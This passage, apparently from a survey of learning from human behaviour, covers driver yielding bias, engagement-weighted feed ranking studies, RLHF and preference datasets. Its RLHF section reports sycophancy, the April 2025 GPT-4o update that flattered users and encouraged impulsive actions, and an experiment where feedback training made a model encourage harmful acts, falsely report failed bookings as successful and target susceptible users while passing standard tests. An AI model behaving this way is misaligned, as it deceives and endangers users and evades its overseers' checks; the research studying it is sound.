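In 2013 the differences in waiting time and number of passing cars were statistically significant, but the difference in whether the first car stopped was not. In 2016 the differences in waiting time and passing cars were smaller and could be due to chance. When Kahn and colleagues included women, the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Only one Black woman completed trials at the marked crossing.

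The clearest difference in 2016 was in where drivers stopped. They stopped behind the painted waiting line, about ten feet before the junction, for 54% of White pedestrians but only 30% of Black pedestrians. Stopping past the line doesn't necessarily endanger anyone, but it leaves pedestrians less room.

Before the city marked the crossing, a car stopped in only 60 of 319 trials. Kahn and colleagues found no clear racial difference in these trials, but one would have been hard to detect with so few drivers stopping.

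*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (Coughenour, Clark and colleagues, 2017) reports mixed results from Las Vegas, where one Black and one White woman acted as pedestrians. In a high-income area, more cars drove through the crossing while the Black woman was already in the road. But drivers there were less likely than drivers in a low-income area to yield to the White woman waiting at the kerb.

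All these experiments used few pedestrians. When each racial group has only three men or one woman, a difference in posture or expression can look like an effect of race, even if the same people cross hundreds of times. The evidence for some racial difference in Portland is fair, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

### From drivers to driving systems

The yielding experiments tested only human drivers, but a system trained on such behaviour could widen the racial gap, as argmax cropping widens a small difference in score. Suppose a developer trained a model on first-car decisions like those recorded in 2016 and programmed the car to do whatever most drivers had done. In those decisions, 56% of drivers stopped for White men and 46% for Black men. If the model could distinguish the two groups and had no other useful information, the car would stop for every White man and no Black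 man. A real system would also use the car's speed and its distance from the crossing, which would make the gap smaller. A fixed rule to stop for anyone waiting would remove the gap regardless of the training data.

Drivers' choices could also affect gaze datasets such as BDD-A, because the clips are chosen for moments when the driver braked. If drivers brake less often for Black pedestrians, fewer clips will show these pedestrians, even if the laboratory viewers pay equal attention to everyone they see.

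Researchers could test a driving system by replaying the same simulated crossing with only the pedestrian's skin tone changed and recording when the car brakes. If it braked later for darker skin, they would still need to check whether it had detected the person late or had detected them in time but failed to yield. If it had failed to yield, they could retrain it on data in which drivers yielded equally often to pedestrians with darker and lighter skin, to test whether it had learned this from the drivers in its original training data.

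### Radiologists' gaze

Some medical programs give more weight to the parts of an image where a radiologist would look. Sirotkina mentions these programs in passing, citing a dataset that combines chest X-rays with eye tracking and dictated reports, but doesn't test any. Radiologists are experts searching for disease, so their gaze should be better evidence of what matters than a museum visitor's, but it is still ambiguous. A radiologist may look at a shadow for a long time because it is suspicious or because it is hard to interpret. Tiredness, which affects radiologists' accuracy, may also affect where they look.

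In medicine, unlike in photo cropping, later tests can often establish whether a patient was ill. Researchers could therefore train the same program with and without the gaze data and compare how much confirmed disease each version finds in different groups of patients.

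## Do feeds trained on engagement show people what they say they want?

Researchers who audit feeds compare what a platform showed people with what those people say they want because, unlike in medicine, no later test can show whether a post deserved the top place in someone's feed.

### How a feed combines its predictions

The feed in the earlier example of two posts ranked them by a single prediction, the chance of a click. Large platforms predict many actions and combine them. For each post a user might see, a model estimates the probability $P(a)$ of every action $a$ that the platform tracks, such as a like, a reply or a report to the moderators. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight $w_a$ and adds up the results:

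$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,P(a)$$

The model learns the probabilities from behaviour data, but the company chooses the weights. Unwelcome actions, such as blocking the author, have negative weights.

X describes its For You feed in these terms and has published much of the code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported researchers' complaints that a release in January 2026 revealed too little to be useful. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent, AI-assisted analysis, lists the weights that X included in a later update. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20, while reporting the post has a weight of −234. Each second of expected viewing time adds 0.004.

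These weights apply to predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that the viewer will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points, as much as it would gain from a 47% chance of a like. According to comments in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, because a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. The weights therefore don't reflect only how much X values each action.

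Suppose a user follows a friend and a political commentator. The friend posts a holiday photo, and the commentator insults the party the user votes for. The model gives the photo a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. It gives the insult a 2% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply, which would be an angry one. If likes have a weight of 0.5, the order depends on the weight of replies:

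| Weight of a reply | Photo | Insult | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.025 | Photo |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.085 | Insult |
| 13.5 | 0.077 | 0.213 | Insult |

The insult moves to the top once the weight exceeds about 3.1. The user and the predictions are the same in every row, and the formula has no term for whether a reply is friendly.

The Washington Post reported in 2021, from leaked company documents, that starting in 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero in 2020.

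Twitter gave replies even more weight. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* describes 2023 weights that made a reply worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. A reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75 retweets. The revised weights in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* made a reply worth 27 likes, and the current weights make it worth ten.

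X has also changed how it treats replies to friends. In August 2026, its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that angry replies had caused people to see more of the posts that provoked them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this reduced such ragebait about tenfold. The post that 404 Media quotes gives no data for the reduction. The boost in the published code is also smaller than he suggested. For original posts between people who follow each other, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making it four times as large. In the example, this raises the photo to 0.090, just above the insult, but an insult with a 1.7% chance of a reply would still come first.

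The weights alone don't show what people see, so researchers have to collect actual feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

### What Twitter's ranking added

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered the page while it recorded the first ten posts in each person's engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, which served as a chronological feed.

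Participants then rated all these posts in random order. They judged which emotions each author expressed, reported how the post made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and said whether the post had changed their own opinion of that side.

The table shows how the engagement-ranked feed differed from the chronological one. Differences are given in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

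| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | not asked | 0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The results in the last row are mixed. Participants wanted the posts Twitter had selected slightly more than the most recent ones, so the ranking did pick up something they valued. It did worse than chronological order only when it selected political posts. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

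Readers of the feed reported more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms test whether a new ranking keeps users coming back.

The comparison controls for whom people follow, unlike many earlier studies of emotional posts. But Twitter's algorithmic feed could also include posts from accounts people didn't follow. Participants might have rated its political posts lower partly because they disliked reading strangers' political views, whatever weights Twitter used.

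### A feed made from people's answers

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that ranked posts by stated preference. They gave a post 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more. They then took the ten highest-scoring posts from each participant's pool of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on readers' opinions of either side.

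In contrast, Agan and colleagues' earlier audit of Facebook, which grouped people by race or religion, found that the engagement-ranked News Feed favoured users' own groups more than users' ratings did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, as well as when they react without thinking.

Another possible explanation is that the small pool of posts, about half of which engagement ranking had selected, contained few civil posts from political opponents. The rule for breaking ties also mattered, because with only three possible answers, many posts must have had the same score. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply without an increase in posts from the reader's own side.

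Nobody used the simulated feed. It ranked posts by answers that participants had already given, but a platform would have to predict most answers, and it has far fewer survey responses than clicks to learn from.

### Do replies pull the feed away from people's values?

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a team led from Stanford (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the values that posts express instead of asking people to rate each post. The team recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They compared the values in the posts with the users' own, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition and security.

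A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts available from accounts the person followed. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated that expressing tradition, security or obedience to rules made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, while expressing care for other people or for nature made it less likely.

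The researchers used rank correlations to compare these results with people's own values. A correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, 0 means that their orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
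| Values the algorithm promoted, repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that matched less well. The average correlation was weak, at −0.15 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.13), and for Republicans the repeat study found a slight match instead.

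Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People reply to posts that offend them, X gives replies a large weight, and the model learns to show more posts like them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded. But if a reply counted as much as 27 likes, as it did in the 2023 weights, replies could account for up to two-thirds of the weighted total.

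The figures in the table don't fully support this explanation. Even if the algorithm had learned only from Democrats' replies, the expected correlation would be about −0.07, not −0.23. The true figure for replies might be more negative, because the researchers recorded only about 65 of them (6.8% of 961 actions by 149 people). The weights could also have changed between 2023 and the autumn of 2024.

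The result may have a simpler explanation. The study appears to compare everyone's values with a single list of promoted values, estimated from all the feeds together. If so, the negative correlation means that X promoted kinds of post that most users ranked low, but it doesn't show that X had learned what provoked each person. Republicans tend to rank tradition and security higher than Democrats do, so a list that favoured those values would suit them better even if nobody replied in anger.

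Epstein and colleagues say that their explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI was less careful in publicising the paper. Its *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. Epstein and colleagues found the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the recorded actions.

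### When the feed's output becomes its training data

The explanation based on replies describes a feedback loop. A woman replies angrily to the commentator's insult, and the platform records the reply. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a higher chance that she will reply to similar posts. The formula multiplies that prediction by the weight of a reply, so more insults reach the top of her feed and she has more opportunities to reply.

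A loop of this kind doesn't have to run out of control. Suppose the woman sees ten insults a day and replies to one. If the feed starts showing her twenty, she will reply to two at the same rate. A model that counts replies would double its estimate of her interest and show her still more. A model that divides replies by the number of insults she saw would still calculate a rate of 10% and leave the feed alone. With the second model, the loop continues only if her behaviour changes. She might become quicker to anger, which would raise the rate, or grow tired of arguing, which would lower it. Epstein and colleagues write of runaway loops, but they collected the feeds over a short period and didn't measure whether the mismatch grew.

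The classic demonstration of a feedback loop is MusicLab, an online experiment that Lerman describes. People listened to songs by unknown artists on a site that made no predictions and ranked the songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. Songs that happened to do well early moved up the list, where more people noticed them. A few songs came to dominate, and they differed between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, which the researchers measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of its success.

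The order of a list can produce this result. Suppose song A has three downloads and song B has two, so A is at the top. Of every 1,000 visitors, 700 play the top song and 300 play the other. If 10% of A's listeners download it, it gains 70 downloads. Song B could be twice as good, with 20% of its listeners downloading it, and still gain only 60. B will stay in second place as long as the site ranks songs by total downloads, and the growing gap will make that position look more deserved.

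MusicLab shows that a feedback loop can magnify chance differences in popularity. The experiment didn't test whether such loops favour anger, since the songs had nothing to do with politics and everyone in the same copy of the site saw the same ranking.

Evidence from working feeds is harder to interpret. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's algorithm reduced the visibility of posts with no likes by 88%. But the researchers counted the likes weeks after the posts appeared. The algorithm may have shown the posts less because it predicted they would get no likes, or they may have got no likes because fewer people saw them, or both.

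Ranking may also change what people post. If angry posts reach more readers, some people will write more of them, and the extra anger will appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues point out that comparing two feeds on the same day would then underestimate the algorithm's influence. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models the interaction between ranking and users' behaviour, but a theoretical model can't establish how strong the effect is on a real platform.

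### Accounts that people go on following

Milli's and Epstein's teams both used the accounts people follow as a record of their deliberate choices. A randomised experiment on X suggests that the algorithm also influences those choices. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid American users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

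Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so some people switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched to the chronological one, and the rest kept what they had. The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started with the same feed and kept it.

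| | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative accounts followed | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Conservative activists followed | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. If we treat the estimates in the two columns as independent, the result of switching off is 0.14 standard deviations away from a full reversal of the change in people's views, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.24. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error.

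Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some of them followed those activists and then saw their posts in whichever feed they used. In a smaller group that ran a browser extension, people who had switched the algorithm on had more posts by conservative accounts even in their chronological feeds, a difference of 9.0 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 15.5).

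The researchers recorded whom 2,387 participants followed, but only after the experiment. They had to infer that people followed activists under the algorithm and kept following them after switching it off. They based this on the finding that people who switched it off ended up following much the same kinds of account as people who didn't. The inference is reasonable, since unfollowing takes effort and most people have little reason to do it. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have been unusual in ways that also made them respond differently. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but this adjustment can't rule out differences in personality.

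The experiment also didn't measure whether people were glad to have found these accounts, and some may have been. Either way, a designer can't treat the list of followed accounts as a record of what people wanted before the algorithm influenced them, and the chronological feed in an audit is not a neutral baseline.

Other experiments have found no political effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Meta experiment tested only switching the algorithm off, which had no political effect on X either. This may explain the lack of effect, but Meta's algorithms might also have had less influence on people's views than X's. To distinguish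 these explanations, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it.

### How far can the surveys be trusted?

Stated preferences have weaknesses too. Milli and colleagues' participants rated about twenty posts each, with several questions per post, and a tired person can tick "no" as thoughtlessly as she clicks. Attention checks removed the most careless participants, but the remaining answers were brief reactions to single posts. Such answers reflect considered preferences better than clicks do only if the question makes people stop and think. The wording was also ambiguous, since "tweets like" this one could mean tweets with the same topic, author or tone.

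Politeness may have distorted the answers in the Facebook audits too, but it can't easily explain the re-ranking results. The feed based on participants' answers had fewer posts by their opponents and just as much hostility towards those opponents. People trying to appear fair-minded probably wouldn't ask for that.

Longer surveys can show whether a preference lasts. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers surveyed people weekly for two months as each used one of three feeds. A feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced people's exposure to toxicity without making the platform less enjoyable. This suggests that people don't miss hostile posts much once they see fewer of them, although this evidence also relies on what people report.

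Asking people about their general values doesn't always reveal what they want to see. A person who values tolerance may want to read an intolerant speech by a politician she intends to vote against. Epstein and colleagues' method would count that speech as a mismatch, even if she were grateful to see it. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, found that feeds ranked by users' stated values differ substantially from engagement-ranked ones, but that difference alone doesn't show that users prefer them. Epstein told 404 Media that he worried about echo chambers of people who share the same values.

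The participants in Milli and colleagues' audit were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. In the audit, 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The difference in party matters because Epstein and colleagues found a larger mismatch for Democrats.

Results from one platform may not apply to another. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) reports an analysis of seven platforms, which found that people tend to engage more with news that suits the dominant politics of the platform they are using. A model trained on engagement could therefore favour conservative posts on one site and liberal posts on another with the same formula. The three main studies all examined Twitter or X between February 2023 and October 2024, and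 X has since lowered the weight it gives to replies.

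## Do language models learn unwanted priorities from the answers people prefer?

Companies use records of what people liked to train both the systems that rank existing posts in social media feeds and the language models that write text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, and after that on data about which answers people prefer, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

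In the standard version, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores should predict which answer people choose:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.0, the formula predicts that 55% of people will choose A. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its earlier behaviour. Nobody reads most of these answers, so the reward model's scores replace human judgement.

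### How a slight taste for agreement grows

Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and the model can go along with it or correct it. Researchers call the habit of going along sycophancy. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the reward model will learn to score it 0.20 higher than the correcting answer, since ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.

What training does with such a gap is the subject of a proof by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

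$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ measures how hard the developers push for a high score. If the answers differ only in whether they agree with the mistake, a gap of 0.20 has these effects:

| Push for reward ($\beta$) | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
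| 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |

A 55–45 split among raters can therefore become a 96–4 split among the model's answers. The last column shows that the result also depends on how the model behaved before anyone rated it.

Some developers skip this training and instead have the model write several answers, then keep the one with the highest score. This is argmax selection again, so the size of the gap doesn't matter if nothing else affects the score. In that case, if 30% of answers agree with the mistake, the highest-scoring of four will agree 76% of the time, and the highest-scoring of sixteen almost always. Real answers also differ in clarity, length and accuracy, which can outweigh a small gap.

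Even when raters choose agreeing answers more often than corrections, the reward model may not favour agreement on average. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is superb. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the time overall. But the reward model scores them about 0.41 higher than corrections in the nine and 4.60 lower in the tenth, so on average it scores corrections about 0.09 higher.

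### Do existing reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user challenge a first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

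So the reward favoured the truth on most prompts. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Over the whole set, a model was more sycophantic after full preference training than before it. One possible reason is that a model that already corrects a mistake nearly every time can get much worse but only slightly better.

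The experiment measured reward models but didn't observe the raters, so it can't show that the raters' choices caused the tilt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

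The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

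Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to launch based on their response.

That trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because one of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. A model trained to get more approval would tend to do well in the trial whether or not its advice was good.

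By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, is plausible but incomplete. Unlike outside researchers who audit a feed, the company knows what it changed. But it reports no test in which it retrained the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data but kept the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

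### What do preference datasets reward?

Raters might favour other things besides agreement. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) aimed to find raters' tastes without guessing them in advance. They analysed seven widely used datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to rebuild each difference from about four out of 32 possible features, and a language model described each feature in words. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

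| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

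LMArena is a public website where visitors vote on answers from competing models. Many of the refusals they voted against were correct refusals of toxic requests, whereas raters in HH-RLHF preferred such refusals. People also differ in whether they prefer agreeable answers. Reddit users favoured answers that were critical and stressed negative consequences, while raters in Community Alignment disliked them. Developers who mix datasets may therefore be training on contradictory preferences.

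The sustainability result shows the risk of inferring values directly from these numbers. About three-quarters of the raters in that dataset placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the raters disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn the unwanted priority of marking down sustainability where it is relevant, even if no rater holds that priority.

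A shared reward model can also override a minority's preferences. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A model trained on everyone's choices together would tend to give that 18% lists too.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features only correlate with people's choices, but they also tested how those choices affect a reward model. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had most clearly rejected a refusal, swapped the winner and the loser, and retrained the model. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, and the one trained with 1,000 swapped votes scored 46.2%. Its performance on other tests hardly changed.

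Only the labels differed between these two models, so the labels caused the difference in safety. However, swapping a vote both removes its influence and teaches the opposite preference. Deleting the same pairs would show more precisely how much harm the original votes had done.

The visitors' preference was less clearly a mistake. Someone who asks for sexual role play and votes for the model that provides it may still endorse that choice on reflection. Objections to rewarding such answers come mainly from developers and other people who don't want a model to help with every request.

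### Training on simulated users

In the GPT-4o update, the feedback came from users instead of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

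In one setting, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave good ratings to a chatbot therapist that encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings to a chatbot that admitted the failure. The original model behaved well in both settings. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the harmful behaviour and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

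Next, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to win over in this way. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to those users and suitable advice to nearly everyone else. In the earlier feed example, averaging spread a minority's bias to everyone. That didn't happen here because the conversations contained clues about which kind of user was writing. Paid raters usually leave no such clues, so a model can exploit only the weaknesses that raters have in common. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

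The model behaved well before the training and badly after it, so the feedback clearly caused the change. But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so we can't tell from the experiment how many real people would. Williams and colleagues cite one study, by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training led models to mislead their human raters. That study concerned factual and coding questions, where less was at stake.

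### What was there before anyone rated an answer?

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may have priorities that the raters never expressed. To separate the language model's influence from the raters', Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, but started some from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They then asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

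The reward models based on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The same difference appeared in ten reward models published by other developers. Christian and colleagues built their reward models from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had trained further after pretraining, but the two language models already differed in this way after pretraining alone.

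Preference data narrowed the gap but did not always close it. With about 100,000 preference pairs, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models largely disappeared, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both. A separately published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because its developers used a method that preserves more of the original model.

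One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" may have little effect on a page of advice. The experiment also compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show which is closer to the raters' preferences. But it does show that a reward model's scores are not simply a record of what the raters wanted.

Movva and colleagues changed the labels but not the starting model, and Christian and colleagues did the opposite. Applying both methods to sycophancy would show how much of it comes from the labels and how much from the starting model, which Williams and colleagues described as unclear in 2024. Researchers could train each of two starting models on two versions of the same preference data, the original and one in which answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user are preferred equally often. If sycophancy depended mostly on the version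 of the data, the raters would be the main source.

### Can eye movements improve the reward?

A choice between two answers doesn't show which sentence the reader disliked, and some researchers hope that eye movements might. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) introduced GazeReward, which gives a reward model information about how people read the text as well as the text itself. They reported that this made the model's predictions of people's preferences significantly more accurate.

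However, eye tracking is expensive, and most preference datasets don't include it. GazeReward therefore uses another model to predict from the text how long a typical reader would spend on each word. These predictions may help the reward model identify which words matter, but they don't show what the person who chose the answer looked at.

Recordings of people judging answers are scarce. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they evaluated answers written by language models, and found that they read preferred and rejected answers differently. As in the food experiments, some of that difference may arise because people have already decided which answer they prefer.

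The latest version, from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, also uses predicted reading times. Readers take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, especially to its right, so Lee and colleagues spread each word's reading time over its neighbours. The table shows how often the reward model picked the preferred answer, averaged over six training runs:

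| Dataset | Examples | Reading times not spread | Reading times spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 8,161 | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,592 | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 63,966 | 65.7% | 74.2% |

Both columns use predicted gaze, so the comparison shows that spreading the gaze times helps, but not that gaze information itself does. Testing that would require a third column for a reward model without any gaze information. Imitating human vision closely also made little difference, since spreading the times equally to the left and right gave 74.2% on OASST1. The largest gain came on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from AI models instead of people, so a better account of how the raters read can't explain it.

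As with clicks, predicting people's preferences more accurately wouldn't improve the priorities a model learns, because it would also reward flattery more reliably when people like being flattered. Reading time is also as ambiguous as a radiologist's gaze, since a reader may slow down at a sentence only because it is badly written.

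## Can a learning system tell a person's values from their habits and mistakes?

Some researchers want learning systems to infer the goal behind a choice instead of just predicting the choice. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns points to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as many points as possible. The inverse version starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

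To tell a person's values from their habits and mistakes, a learning system needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. The usual assumption, called noisy rationality, is that people sometimes choose badly but make better choices more often. Suppose a man opens an upsetting post on 73% of nights and puts his phone away on the others. Under the logistic formula used for reward models, opening the post must be worth about 1 point more to him than putting the phone away, since ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99.

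If a person's mistakes are random, a learning system can still infer his values, because the mistakes average out over many choices. But Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people's mistakes follow patterns. Some people smoke every day while wishing to quit. A program that assumes mistakes are random would treat each cigarette as further evidence that they want to smoke.

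### Three explanations for a midnight habit

Suppose the man opens an enraging post at midnight thirty nights in a row. The simplest explanation is that he wants to read such posts.

He may instead want to sleep but give in to temptation. Psychologists often model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value is multiplied by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Say the post is worth 1 point to him when he opens it at midnight, a good night's sleep is worth 3 points at eight in the morning, and *k* is 0.5 per hour. At four in the afternoon, the post is eight hours away and counts for 1/5 = 0.2, while the sleep is sixteen hours away and counts for 3/9 = 0.33, so he plans to go to bed. At midnight, the post counts for its full 1 point and the sleep, now eight hours away, for only 3/5 = 0.6, so he opens the post.

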